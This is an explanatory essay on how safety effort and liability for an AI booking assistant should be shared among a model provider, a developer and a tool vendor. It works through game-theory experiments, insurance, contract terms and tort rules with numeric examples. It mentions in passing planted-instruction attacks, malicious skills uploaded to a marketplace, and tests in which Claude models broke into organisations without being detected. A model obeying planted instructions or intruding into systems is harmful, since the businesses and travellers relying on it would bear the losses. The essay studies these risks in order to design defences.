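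Now suppose a regulator requires the developer to keep the chance of failure at or below 5%, which takes a total of 3.0 units. The provider can invest nothing, leave the work to the developer, and receive 47.5, so the chance of failure rises from 2% to 5%. But if the developer could deduct the full cost of that work from the fee it pays the provider, the provider would be left with 44.5 and would rather keep investing. In Tsoy's model, the provider bears only part of each developer's extra cost, but it does so for every developer it serves, which is enough to keep the requirement from backfiring.

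So it matters what the firms bargain over and when. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms bargain over how to share revenue and fix the shares before either invests. The provider then loses nothing when the developer's costs rise, as long as the developer stays in business. In Tsoy's model, the fee is set after the provider invests, and a developer that expects to do more safety work pays a lower fee.

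Both arrangements probably exist. A small developer that pays a provider's published price cannot deduct its compliance costs from that price, so it is closer to the first model. A bank or an airline that negotiates its own terms is closer to the second.

Competition seems to matter least to this disagreement. In Tsoy's model, it affects how much developers invest, but the reason floors don't backfire would apply equally to a single developer. Laufer and colleagues leave open how competition would change their results.

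### What evidence would settle it

The most useful evidence would show what developers do when a provider's safety work changes. Suppose a new version of a model resists planted instructions much better than the last one. If the travel company then drops a filter or checks fewer bookings by hand, its effort substitutes for the provider's, as Tsoy assumes. If it keeps all its safeguards, that supports Laufer and colleagues' assumption that developers add the same amount regardless. One company might keep a filter out of habit or because of a long contract, so researchers would need records from many developers over several model updates.

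They would also need to know what each further improvement costs. A developer could record what it spent to reduce wrong answers from 4% to 2%, and then from 2% to 1%, along with the losses it avoided each time. These figures would show how quickly costs rise and benefits shrink. Contracts would show whether customers that must meet stricter safety requirements negotiate lower fees. If they do, the provider pays for some of the work it leaves to them.

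A more direct test would compare the provider's effort before and after a new rule for developers. If the rule covered medical products but not legal ones, researchers could check whether the provider cut its medical safety work relative to its legal safety work. General training would be a poor measure because it serves both markets, so a rule in one may barely affect it. The provider might also increase its medical work for an unrelated reason, such as launching its own health product.

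Little of this information is public, and developers have little reason to publish what they spend on safety or pay for access. Regulators could ask for these figures when they introduce a floor. Until regulators have the figures, a floor on developers alone is risky if it is close to the current level of safety. Adding a floor on the provider would reduce that risk.

### Tool vendors and the weakest link

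In both models, the developer can replace any safety work the provider leaves out, at a cost. That assumption is reasonable for wrong answers in ordinary use. But neither model includes a tool vendor, and a developer cannot fix a vulnerability in a payment firm's code by checking the assistant's answers more carefully. So neither model covers the weakest-link case, where floors work quite differently.

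In the earlier weakest-link example, the vendor made an effort of at most 0.69, and the system worked half the time at best. Suppose a regulator sets a minimum effort of 1.2 for the vendor alone. The provider and the developer would each be willing to exceed 1.2 if the others did, so they can match the vendor. The probability that the system works then rises to as much as 0.70. The vendor's payoff falls from 0.31 to 0.20, but the vendor still gains from taking part. Setting the same minimum for the developer alone would achieve nothing, because the vendor would stay at 0.69 or below.

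Even a weak floor can help in this case. Without one, the three firms could settle at any common effort from zero to 0.69. A floor of 0.5 on all three is below their best equilibrium, so it is weak in Laufer and colleagues' sense. But it rules out effort below 0.5, so the system works at least 39% of the time.

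## Do firms prevent failures together, or limit their own losses?

In the weakest-link example, the three firms could settle at many levels of effort. All three would prefer the highest, but theory alone doesn't show that they would reach it. In laboratory experiments on the same kind of game, large groups usually end up near the lowest level. Firms can also accept that failures will happen and limit their own losses, an option that most of these experiments leave out.

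### How groups fall to the lowest effort

The best-known experiment is in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking. A student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times the student's own effort. The experimenters then announced the lowest effort, and the group played again.

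| Student's own effort | Lowest effort in the group is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Any level is a Nash equilibrium if every student chooses it, and everyone earns the most when all choose 7. But a student who chooses 7 earns only 10 cents if even one other student chooses 1.

*An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that the students' first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% of them had reached the lowest level. They seem to have understood the game. When the experimenters made effort free, 84% chose level 7 immediately, and when the cost was restored, 84% dropped to level 1 within five rounds.

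Pairs did much better with the same payoffs. Among students who kept the same partner, 90% reached level 7 within seven rounds. Students who changed partners every round showed no clear trend.

Arithmetic explains much of the difference. Suppose a student thinks each other player is 95% likely to choose 7 and will otherwise choose 1. In a pair, choosing 7 is worth $1.24 on average, far more than the guaranteed 70 cents from choosing 1. In a group of 15, the chance that all 14 others choose 7 is only 49%, so choosing 7 is worth slightly less than 70 cents on average, and a student who is confident in each of the others can still have good reason to choose the lowest level.

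Crawford also describes a version in which payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its lowest. Groups of nine almost always converged on their first-round median. One careless player could not reduce the whole group to their level, but a group that started with mediocre effort usually stayed there.

Later experiments with the original game suggest that coordination starts to break down in quite small groups. Groups of three finished at average efforts of about 3.5 to 4, and groups of six at about 1.5. Letting players send messages before they chose improved coordination considerably, though some groups still failed to sustain a high level. Starting with a small, successful group and gradually adding members who knew its history also worked.

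### How far these results apply to firms

The booking assistant involves four firms. *Do we all coordinate in the long run?* (Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe, 2023) tested whether more rounds or higher stakes would help groups of four reach the best outcome. Some groups played 10 rounds and others 50, and some played for five times as much money per round. Only 7 of the 78 groups reached the best outcome. Playing more rounds made almost no difference (4 of 40 groups succeeded, compared with 3 of 38), and higher stakes also made almost no difference.

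An earlier experiment by Berninghaus and Ehrhart had found the opposite. One of six groups succeeded in games of 10 rounds, and five of six in games of 90. But these samples are very small, and the longer games also had lower stakes per round. Gärtner and colleagues separated the effect of game length from that of stakes and had many more groups. However, they made effort less rewarding than in some earlier experiments, so their results may be unusually pessimistic. If a player in their game feared that someone might choose level 1, choosing level 7 made sense only if the player was at least two-thirds sure that nobody would, compared with half sure in the 1990 game.

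So a long business relationship may not be enough, and the ability to choose partners probably matters more. In experiments by Riedl, players could decide whom to interact with, and groups of any size reached the best outcome. Careful players excluded careless ones in the early rounds, and the careless ones learned to do better. Total payoffs were 40% to 60% higher than when players could not choose their partners.

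A travel company could exclude a search firm, since it can find another one. Excluding a model provider would be harder, because there are few leading providers and the travel company may be one of thousands of customers. Exclusion also requires knowing who was careless, and after an attack the firms may know only that somebody's defences failed.

Existing relationships matter too. Starmer reports experiments in which close-knit groups were very likely to reach the better outcomes. The main reason seemed to be members' expectations of one another rather than concern for each other's payoffs, although this analysis was exploratory. Two companies whose engineers have worked together for years may have similar expectations, but a developer who adds an unknown vendor's tool from a marketplace has no such basis for trust.

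The laboratory results therefore probably apply best to large, open collections of tools, where firms are strangers and nobody negotiates. They apply less well to a provider and a major customer with a negotiated contract, though even there they are a reason not to assume that firms will coordinate just because all of them would benefit. But experiments with students playing for small sums cannot show how often real firms fail to coordinate, and in most of these games a player who feared the worst could respond only by making less effort.

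### When self-insurance replaces protection

Grossklags and colleagues added *self-insurance* as another response in the 2008 paper that introduced the weakest-target game. Each party can buy *protection*, which makes a successful attack less likely, or self-insurance, which reduces its own loss if an attack succeeds. A firewall is protection, and a backup copy of the data is self-insurance.

A party's expected payoff is

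M − p × L × (1 − s) × (1 − H) − b × e − c × s

M is the money the party starts with, p is the chance of an attack and L is the loss if it succeeds. The party chooses a level of protection e and a level of self-insurance s, each between 0 and 1. Full protection costs b and full self-insurance costs c. H is the combined protection of all the parties, which under the weakest-link rule is the lowest e chosen. The party's loss therefore depends on everyone's protection but only on its own self-insurance.

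Suppose the expected loss without any precautions (p × L) is 10, full protection costs 4 and full self-insurance costs 5. A firm that matches the lowest protection level among the other firms, e, pays 4e and still expects to lose 10 × (1 − e), for a total of 10 − 6e. Full self-insurance costs 5 whatever the other firms do, so it costs the same as matching when e is 5/6 and less when e is lower.

| Lowest protection among the firms | Expected cost of matching it | Cost of self-insurance |
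|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 5.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 5 |

At 0.8, the defences stop four attacks in five, but each firm would do better to drop all its protection and self-insure. Once all the firms do this, every attack succeeds and each firm pays 5, whereas each would pay only 4 if they all protected fully.

In general, firms prefer self-insurance when the lowest protection level is below (pL − c)/(pL − b). This threshold rises as self-insurance gets cheaper, which makes protection harder to sustain. If self-insurance cost 8, firms would keep protecting at any common level above one-third. If it cost 4.5, they would need a common level of at least 0.92, and if it cost less than 4, no firm would protect.

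Having more partners can also lead a firm to self-insure instead of protecting. Suppose a firm thinks each partner is 95% likely to protect fully and will otherwise do nothing. With two partners, the chance that at least one fails to protect is just under 10%, so full protection has an expected cost of 4.98, slightly less than self-insurance. With three partners, the expected cost rises to 5.43, and the firm self-insures. Grossklags and colleagues conclude that in a large group, even a slight suspicion that one party will stop protecting can make everyone self-insure.

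Firms can also choose self-insurance under the other rules. In the paper, combined protection under total effort is the average of all firms' levels. With three firms, full protection by one reduces its own expected loss by only 3.33 but costs 4, so all three self-insure. Under best shot, if the developer protects at a cost of 4 and the others do nothing, no firm gains by changing its choice, and the total cost is 4 instead of 15. The paper's conclusion that no stable outcome includes protection, because every firm wants to stop as soon as another starts, therefore seems too strong. The difficulty is agreeing on which firm will protect.

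### How one firm's cheap exit affects the others

Real firms differ in their losses and costs. In *Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang extend the model to include such differences. Protection lasts only if the lowest level any party chooses is high enough that every party prefers protecting to its alternative. If the party with the most attractive alternative stops protecting, the others' protection is worth nothing.

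Suppose each firm behind the booking assistant would pay 4 for full protection. The provider expects to lose 6 without precautions and can self-insure for 4.2. The developer expects to lose 10 and can self-insure for 8. The vendor expects to lose 5 and has no affordable way to self-insure. If all three protect at a level of 0.8, the provider gains slightly by switching to self-insurance.

| | Expected cost when all protect at 0.8 | Expected cost after the provider switches |
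|---|---|---|
| Provider | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Developer | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| Vendor | 4.2 | 5.0 |

The provider saves 0.2, while the developer and the vendor together lose 3.6. Both stop protecting because their own protection no longer achieves anything.

The same paper reports a small pilot experiment at Berkeley, in which students set their protection with one slider and their self-insurance with another. Two pairs and one group of three played 150 rounds of five seconds each, with attacks in about a third of the rounds. The players did not know how many others were in the game, what the others were doing, or that the lowest protection level mattered. None of the games settled at a predicted equilibrium.

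One pair reached high protection but kept paying for a lot of self-insurance, even though few attacks got through after round 50. In the group of three, one player soon chose low protection and high self-insurance, another later did much the same, and the third never adapted. Seven players are too few to show what people usually do. But their ignorance was realistic, because few firms could tell when their partners' protection has fallen below 5/6, which the model assumes they can do.

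In practice, one measure can both prevent failures and limit losses. The paper gives the example of spam filters, which block some messages and make the rest less of a nuisance. The travel company's spending limit similarly stops some fraudulent charges and makes others smaller. Anthropic's separation of its model weights from its business software did not stop Cathedral from getting in, but it limited what the intruders could reach.

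### Why a firm might wait for an attack

A firm may delay protection even when no partner is involved. Böhme and Moore's *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2009) models a defender with several possible weaknesses who doesn't know which is easiest to attack. The attacker exploits the easiest one, the defender fixes it, and the attacker moves to the next easiest until attacks are no longer profitable. Each attack causes the defender a loss but also shows where to spend money.

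Suppose the travel company's assistant has five possible weaknesses, and fixing each would cost $30,000. Only two are easy enough to be worth an attacker's time, but the company doesn't know which two. Fixing all five in advance would cost $150,000. If each attack costs the company $40,000, waiting for two attacks and then making two repairs would cost $140,000, which is $10,000 less. If the company knew which two to fix, it could fix them in advance for $60,000.

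Waiting is a bad choice if late repairs are expensive. If the company had to redesign a finished product, at $45,000 per repair, waiting would cost $170,000, compared with $150,000 for fixing everything at the start. Even when late repairs are cheap enough that waiting saves the company money, it can be bad for society. If each attack cost travellers another $20,000 that nobody repaid, the total cost of waiting would be $180,000, also more than fixing everything at the start.

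This may explain some of the behaviour in the 2026 incidents even if no one was free riding. ClawHub added a way to report suspicious skills only after outsiders had found hundreds of malicious ones, and some developers patched their use of MCP after OX Security contacted them. Ordinary neglect could also explain these actions.

The argument for waiting assumes that a firm will notice an attack and survive it. Two of the three organisations that Claude models broke into during Anthropic's tests had not detected the intrusion, so they could not have learned from it. A small vendor might not survive its first serious breach. When several firms share a weakness, each may also hope that another is attacked first, so that it can learn from the attack without being harmed itself.

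### Contract terms that move losses

Backups and spending limits reduce the total loss, while a contract can reduce one firm's loss by shifting it to another. For the firm that benefits, such a term works like very cheap self-insurance and gives it less reason to invest in protection. Whether safety suffers depends on whether the firm that now bears the loss can prevent it.

A *liability cap* is a limit on what a supplier must pay when something goes wrong, such as the fees the customer paid over the past year. Suppose the travel company pays its provider $50,000 a year, and a serious failure would cost $400,000. Without a cap, the provider would have to repay the full $400,000. The provider could spend $30,000 on a safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of such a failure from 20% to 5%.

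| | Provider's yearly gain from the safeguard | Travel company's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Provider repays the whole loss | $60,000 | $0 |
| Provider's liability capped at $50,000 | $7,500 | $52,500 |

With the cap, the provider has no reason to pay for the safeguard. If the travel company can buy an equally good one for $30,000, it will, and the cap does no harm. If only the provider can add the safeguard, the travel company would have to pay the provider to add it and then trust that the provider had done so.

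Caps mainly discourage safety work that protects a single customer or a small market. If the same safeguard protected five such customers, the provider would save $37,500 a year even with the cap, and the work would pay for itself. Negotiated fees can cancel out the effect of shifting a loss from one firm to another, as in Tsoy's model. But a small developer that accepts a provider's published terms is less likely to get a discount for bearing more risk.

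*Disclaimers* can either shift a loss to someone else or help prevent it. If the website warns that the assistant may misread cancellation terms and links to the hotel's own page, some travellers will check and avoid the mistake. The same warning in paragraph 40 of the terms of service might only make it harder for travellers to get their money back. Technical documentation can also do either. Anthropic's advice to be careful with local MCP tools prevents harm if developers read it and can follow it, but otherwise it mostly determines who gets blamed.

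An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's losses or legal claims. If the provider indemnifies the travel company against claims about the model's output, the provider has more reason to improve the model, but the travel company has less reason to check the output unless the indemnity applies only when it keeps certain safeguards on. It makes sense for the travel company to indemnify the provider against claims that arise from the travel company's own choices, such as letting the assistant make payments without approval. Either indemnity is limited by what the firm giving it can pay. A vendor with $50,000 in assets can promise to cover a $400,000 loss, but it can't pay that much, so the promise gives it little extra reason to be careful.

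### What an insurance company changes

The travel company could also buy insurance against the loss. Grossklags and colleagues cite Ehrlich and Becker, who found that bought insurance tends to replace self-insurance but can go together with protection. That makes sense if the insurer charges less to customers who protect themselves.

Suppose the travel company now bears the whole $400,000 loss and can buy the $30,000 safeguard itself. Its expected loss is $80,000 a year without the safeguard and $20,000 with it. If the insurer charges those amounts, the company spends $30,000 to save $60,000 on its premium. If the insurer can't tell which customers have the safeguard and charges everyone the same, an insured company gains nothing from buying it.

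The insurer could instead leave part of the loss with the customer. This part, the *deductible*, would have to exceed $200,000 for the safeguard to be worth buying, because the safeguard prevents a failure in only 15% of years. A deductible that large would defeat much of the purpose of insurance for a small company. It would be better for the insurer to inspect the safeguard, but much of a system's safety depends on a model that neither the insurer nor its customer can examine.

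An insurer might also exclude AI failures from its policies. This restores a company's full incentive to prevent a failure if the company can afford the loss. But a company with only $100,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so the safeguard is worth at most $15,000 a year to it. It won't adopt the safeguard, and after a serious failure it won't be able to pay the travellers most of their compensation. Exclusions therefore work worst for the small developers and vendors that are most likely to be a weak link.

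Insurers may exclude AI claims because many could arrive at once, even if they think developers are careful. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 developers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, it will rarely pay more than twice that. If all the developers use the same model and a single flaw causes all the failures, it will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in one year out of a hundred. Better safeguards at one developer would do little to reduce that risk. The model provider could reduce it much more, but has little reason to do so for the insurer's sake if a liability cap protects it from the claims and the insurer has contracts only with developers.

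## Which liability rule would make each firm take enough care?

Contracts can shift a loss away from the firm that could have prevented it, and the people harmed often have no say in those contracts. Liability law can shift the loss back to that firm. Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a *negligence rule*, it pays only if it took less than *due care*, the standard the court sets. Either rule can make a single firm take enough care, but with several firms the better rule depends on how their efforts combine.

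### How the two rules work for one firm

The economic theory of these rules goes back to Brown (1973), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*, which introduced the first formal economic model of accident law, according to *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort*. As Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains, a firm in such a model spends x on care and causes harm h with probability p(x). The best level of care minimises the total cost

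x + p(x) × h

Suppose the travel company can buy up to two checks on its booking assistant at $30,000 each. A serious failure costs travellers $400,000, and its yearly chance is 20% with no checks, 8% with one and 5% with two.

| Checks | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| One | $30,000 | $32,000 | $62,000 |
| Two | $60,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |

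Under strict liability the company bears the total, so it buys one check. Under a negligence rule with due care set at one check, it would expect to pay $80,000 in damages if it bought none, but only the $30,000 cost of the check if it bought one. A second check would gain it nothing. Both rules therefore lead the company to take the same care.

The two rules differ in who bears the remaining $32,000. Under strict liability the company bears it and will raise its prices to match. Under the negligence rule the loss falls on the travellers. Unless customers understand the risk, the product then looks cheaper to them than it is, and the company sells too much of it. Shavell explains that this happens because courts mostly judge negligence by a firm's care, not by how much it sells.

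Brown also studied accidents that the victim could help prevent. Under plain strict liability, victims get full compensation and have no reason to be careful. Under a negligence rule, the injurer takes due care to avoid liability, so the victim bears the loss and is careful too. The firms behind an AI system can also be in the victim's position. If the developer has to compensate the provider fully for every failure, the provider loses nothing when the system fails.

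### Total effort: one firm should bear the whole loss

Varian's model includes only the firms' own losses. Suppose that a failure in the three-firm example also costs travellers and hotels 18. The provider still values a working system at 10 and pays 2 per unit of effort, the developer's figures are 6 and 1, and the vendor's are 2 and 1. The results that follow are new calculations for this example, not published findings.

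A working system is now worth 36 to everyone together. Under total effort, the cheapest unit of effort costs 1, so the optimum is ln 36 ≈ 3.58 units, at which the system works with probability 0.97. Without liability, the developer stops at ln 6 ≈ 1.79 units, and the probability falls to 0.83.

Varian shows that the firm with the lowest cost of effort should face a charge equal to everyone else's losses. For the developer, that charge is 30, made up of 18 for the outsiders and 12 for the other two firms. With its own loss of 6, it has 36 at stake and chooses effort of ln 36. Its payoff falls from 3.21 to 1.42, so it still gains from taking part. If it owed only the outsiders' 18, it would choose only ln 24, and the probability of no failure would be 0.96.

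Dividing the outsiders' loss equally works less well, although it sounds fairer. Each firm would owe 6, which gives the developer a benefit-cost ratio of 12 and the other two a ratio of 8. The developer would still make all the effort, but only up to ln 12, and the probability would be 0.92. The other two firms would owe a combined 12, but this would not make them add any effort.

Economists call the firm that should pay in such cases the *least-cost avoider*. Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, gives the example of a driver and a pedestrian who both cause an accident, in the sense that either could have prevented it. The one who could have prevented it at lower cost should pay. Shavell points out that this reasoning assumes either party could have prevented the accident alone. The reasoning therefore suits best shot as well as total effort. Under best shot, making the developer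 fully liable also settles who should act, because the other firms are fully compensated and have no reason to act.

The vendor's effort costs the same as the developer's, so full liability on the vendor would work equally well in theory. But a small vendor is less likely to have the money to pay damages. Varian also warns, citing Shavell's 1987 book *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, that the least-cost-avoider doctrine is correct only in rather special circumstances, and total effort is one of them.

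### Weakest link: every firm needs a reason to take care

Under weakest link, one more unit of effort from every firm costs 4 and is worth 36 × e^(−x). The optimum is ln 9 ≈ 2.20 units each, which gives a 0.89 probability that the system works. Full liability on the developer no longer achieves this. If the developer is liable only for the outsiders' loss of 18, the vendor still stops at ln 2 units and the system works half the time. If the developer is also liable for the other firms' losses, the provider and the vendor have nothing at stake, so they make no effort and the system is certain to fail.

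Varian concludes that this case requires a negligence rule. Suppose the court sets due care at ln 9 for each firm, and the provider and developer meet it. A vendor that does less must pay for everyone else's losses of 34 and bear its own loss of 2. With 36 at stake, more effort is worth its cost up to ln 9. The vendor stops there because its liability ends and further effort achieves nothing. Varian credits Brown with first establishing this result and adds that a negligence rule can also produce the right efforts under total effort.

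Equilibria in which the firms take less care may still exist, but Varian argues that due care gives the firms a *focal point*, a level that each can expect the others to choose. A focal point may not be enough, since the students in van Huyck and colleagues' experiment could all see that level 7 was best, and large groups still fell to level 1.

A legal standard has the advantage of penalizing firms that fall short of it. Suppose all three firms make an effort of only ln 2, and the court divides the outsiders' loss equally among the negligent ones. Each firm then expects to pay 3. A vendor that raises its effort to ln 9 spends another 1.50 but avoids that expected payment, even though the system is no safer. The developer has the same reason to raise its effort. The provider would then be the only negligent firm and would have to pay the whole 18 if the loss occurred, so it would raise its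 effort too.

But this works only if courts hold a firm liable for carelessness that made no difference. Shavell illustrates the usual principle with a surgeon who operates negligently but is not liable because the patient would have died anyway. Each of the three careless firms could likewise argue that extra care on its part would have been useless because the other two were just as careless. If the court accepted that argument from all three, none would pay damages and the firms could stay at ln 2.

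Strict liability can also support the optimum if the court divides the outsiders' loss in the right proportions. If the provider bears 8, the developer 3 and the vendor 7, their total stakes are 18, 9 and 9. Each firm then has a benefit-cost ratio of 9 and is willing to raise its effort to ln 9 if the others do the same. However, every lower common effort is also an equilibrium, and the rule does not reward a firm for raising its effort first.

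| Rule | Total effort | Weakest link, at best |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Developer pays outsiders' losses | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Developer pays everyone's losses | 0.97 | 0 |
| Each firm pays a third of outsiders' losses | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Shares of 8, 3 and 7 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Negligence rule with ideal standards | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Optimum | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The figures are the probabilities that the system works. Making the developer pay for everything is the best simple rule for wrong answers that any firm could have prevented, and the worst for a tool that only its vendor can secure. Equal shares do fairly well in both columns, which may matter if a court cannot tell which kind of failure occurred. The negligence rule does best, but only if the court knows the right standard for each firm. Under total effort, that standard is ln 36 for the developer and zero for the others.

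### When shared liability can be efficient

The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 why people who share the results of joint work usually have too little reason to make an effort. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the proof. The members of a team produce a single output and divide all of it among themselves, but they cannot see one another's effort. If output falls, nobody knows who did less, so everyone's pay has to fall by enough to deter each of them. In a team of three similar members, total pay would have to fall by about three times the lost output. But members who divide exactly what they produce can together lose only the lost output.

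The same problem affects firms that share liability. To choose the right effort, each firm that should contribute must stand to lose the full 36. With three such firms, their combined stake would be 108, but a failure costs only 36. This problem didn't arise in the total-effort example because one firm could efficiently do all the work.

Suppose instead that each further unit of effort costs more than the last, as in the earlier example. All three firms should then contribute, and the optimal probability of avoiding a failure is 0.96. If the firms together bear exactly the losses from a failure, and none of them profits from one, the best division of those losses gives 0.93. A due-care standard for each firm could close the gap. So could fines that make every firm bear the full loss of 36, with the extra 72 going to the state.

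Border describes a private version of the fine, in which team members receive nothing if their output falls below the target. Rasmusen doubts that a team would throw everything away because it had produced 99 units instead of 100. A fine paid to the state does not rely on the firms' willingness to punish themselves.

Legros and Matthews (1993) found that free riding may harm partnerships less than economists had generally thought. Some partnerships can be fully efficient while still sharing everything among their members, including those with Leontief technology, the standard form of weakest link. Holmström's theorem assumes that extra effort by any one member raises output. Under weakest link it doesn't, so it is enough for the members' stakes to add up to the total value and be proportional to their costs. The firms' costs are 2, 1 and 1, so their stakes in the total of 36 should be 18,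 9 and 9. The shares of 8, 3 and 7 produce these stakes.

*Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships* (Legros, 1989) gives a more general condition under which sharing can also be efficient. Whenever one partner falls short, the result must show that at least one other partner was not the cause. The rest can then pay that partner a penalty, which can be large without any money leaving the group. If the travel company's logs showed that the payment tool had made a charge the model never requested, the provider would be cleared, and the vendor and developer could pay it the penalty.

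More detailed records make this easier. *Joint Production in Teams* finds that an efficient division that requires no member to pay more than it can is generally possible if the number of separate measurements exceeds the total number of effort choices divided by one less than the number of members. A record of only whether the system failed provides one measurement. Three firms that each choose one kind of effort would need two, such as the rate of wrong answers and the rate of unauthorised charges, and they would need four if each chose two kinds of effort.

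Partnerships that fail these tests can still come close to efficiency if one partner occasionally supplies too little effort, but that would be hard to accept for safety. In Legros's two-partner example, each partner should supply one unit of effort. When one supplies nothing, a total below one unit proves that the other fell short. These occasions are rare, so the penalty has to be very large, and Legros and Matthews find that the amount partners can afford to pay limits how close they can get to efficiency.

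Identifying which firm took too little care is harder with AI systems because their failures depend partly on luck. Whether a vendor suffers a breach doesn't reliably show how careful it was. Rasmusen notes that such randomness brings back free riding even when a team is willing to give up its output. The weakest-link shares still work, since they depend only on how effort changes the probability of failure. But the methods that rely on identifying who fell short would need evidence from many failures.

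### When the vendor cannot pay

The figures so far are for firms that can pay what they owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) studies parties that cannot. Such a party ignores any liability beyond its assets, like the small company without insurance in the earlier example, so it may take too little care or take up an activity that does more harm than good.

Suppose the vendor's share of damages is 7 but it can pay only 1. Its stake falls from 9 to 3, so it raises its care only to ln 3, and the best probability under weakest link drops from 0.89 to 0.67. Neither higher damages nor stricter rules for the provider and the developer would change this.

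Shavell shows that a negligence rule is more robust than strict liability when a firm can't pay for all the harm, because a firm that takes due care escapes liability entirely instead of only reducing the chance that it has to pay. If the vendor can pay 3, strict liability leads it to stop at ln 5, for a probability of 0.80. Under negligence, after counting its gain from the system, the vendor loses 0.42 by meeting the standard of ln 9 and at least 0.61 by falling short, so it complies. In this example, a vendor that can pay slightly more than 2 would meet the standard under negligence, but under strict liability it would take that much care only if it could pay the full 7. A vendor that can pay only 1 would ignore the negligence standard and stay at ln 3.

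*Joint and several liability* lets the victim collect the whole loss from any one of the liable firms. Travellers would then receive the missing 6 from the provider or the developer, but the vendor would still have only 3 at stake and no more reason to be careful than before.

The effect of joint and several liability on safety depends on whether the richer firms respond by policing the vendor. Under separate shares, the provider and the developer would together gain 2.7 if they and the vendor all raised their effort from ln 3 to ln 9. Under joint and several liability they would gain 4.0, because they would also have to cover the 6 that the vendor leaves unpaid less often. The extra effort would leave the vendor only 0.43 worse off, so they could easily compensate it. But they already had a good reason to do so under separate shares. If they didn't because they could not check the vendor's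 work, increasing their liability would not solve that problem.

The other firms could offer the vendor a bonus instead. Rasmusen discusses an employer who cannot fine a penniless executive and so has to reward success. If the other firms paid the vendor 6 whenever the system worked, its stake would rise from 3 to 9 without anyone inspecting its code. The bonus would cost them 5.3 on average, more than the 4.0 they would gain, so they would need to cut the vendor's basic fee by at least 1.3. The vendor should accept the lower fee, since the bonus is worth far more to it than the extra effort costs, but if the fee is already very small, there is little to cut.

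Legros and Matsushima (1991) find something similar for partnerships with partly random output. Whether efficiency is possible depends on the partners' average ability to pay, not on how much each can pay individually. How the total is divided among them does matter if each partner must also be willing to take part.

A vendor can also escape liability because nobody brings it to court. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish this "disappearing defendant" from one that cannot pay. If courts caught the vendor only half the time, its expected share would fall from 7 to 3.5, and it would stop at ln 5.5, for a probability of 0.82. The standard remedy in Shavell's survey is to double the damages when the chance of being caught is one half. Doubling restores the right incentive for a vendor that can pay 14, but it would not deter a criminal who uploads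 a malicious skill under a false name and has no assets within a court's reach.

### What courts would have to know

A court that applies strict liability needs to know how much harm occurred and who caused it. Under a negligence rule, it must also determine how careful the firm was and how careful it should have been. The standard of care is especially hard to set for AI systems. For example, the right standard for the travel company's filter depends on how many attacks the provider's training already stops, and the court may be no better able to measure that than the company is.

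Shavell notes in his survey that due care can cover only what a court can observe. A court can see whether a vendor commissioned a security test, but perhaps not how seriously its engineers took the results. Under a negligence rule, the vendor might therefore buy the test but neglect the repairs. Strict liability gives it a reason to make the repairs too, provided it can pay the damages.

Firms that don't know how a court will judge them often take more care than the standard requires, to avoid being found negligent. This extra care makes the system safer under total effort, but under weakest link it is wasted unless every firm takes it. If firms know that the standard is too low, they will take no more care than it requires, and if it is much too high, some will prefer to be negligent and pay damages.

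Separating the causes of a failure is a problem under both rules. Shavell describes a traditional approach in which a firm is liable only if it was more than 50% likely to have caused the harm. If a wrong charge is equally likely to have come from any of the three firms, each has a one-third chance of having caused it, so none pays. If this happened in every case, the firms would have no more incentive to take care than they would without liability.

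The alternative is *proportional liability*, under which a firm with a one-third chance of having caused the harm pays a third of it. In the example, this is the rule of equal shares, which gives probabilities of 0.92 under total effort and 0.88 under weakest link. Shavell shows that proportional liability can give firms exactly the right incentives, but his result assumes that each accident has a single cause. When a planted instruction gets past the model's training, the developer's filter and the vendor's spending limit, the harm doesn't have a single cause. Any of the three safeguards could have prevented it, so there may be no answer to the question of which firm caused it.

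These objections seem to me strongest against a negligence rule that depends on calculating the ideal effort for each firm. They are weaker against a standard that requires a few visible precautions, such as isolating tools or getting approval for payments. A court can verify those precautions, although they are only part of what makes a system safe.

### Who pays for the vendor's extra care

A negligence rule could drive the vendor away even if the court were perfectly informed. Due care of ln 9 costs the vendor 2.20, while its expected value from the system is 1.78, so it loses 0.42. In the best equilibrium without liability, it gains 0.31. Under strict liability with a share of 7, it would lose 1.20, because it would also pay damages when a failure occurred despite its care. If the vendor can leave for a payoff of zero, it will leave under either rule unless its customers pay it more.

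Under the negligence rule, the other firms can afford to compensate the vendor. The safer system leaves the provider better off by 0.88 and the developer by 0.83, and an extra payment of 0.73 would restore the vendor to its earlier position. The standard makes the payment easier to agree on because the threat of liability makes the vendor take care, so the customers don't have to rely on its promise. This works only if the vendor has enough assets to take the threat seriously.

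Strict liability would cost the firms more than the negligence rule. Even with their efforts at the optimum, together they would be 1.0 worse off than without liability, because they would expect to pay 2 in damages. Under the negligence rule, the outsiders would bear that 2. The choice between the rules therefore depends partly on who should bear the losses from accidents that still happen when everyone has been careful.

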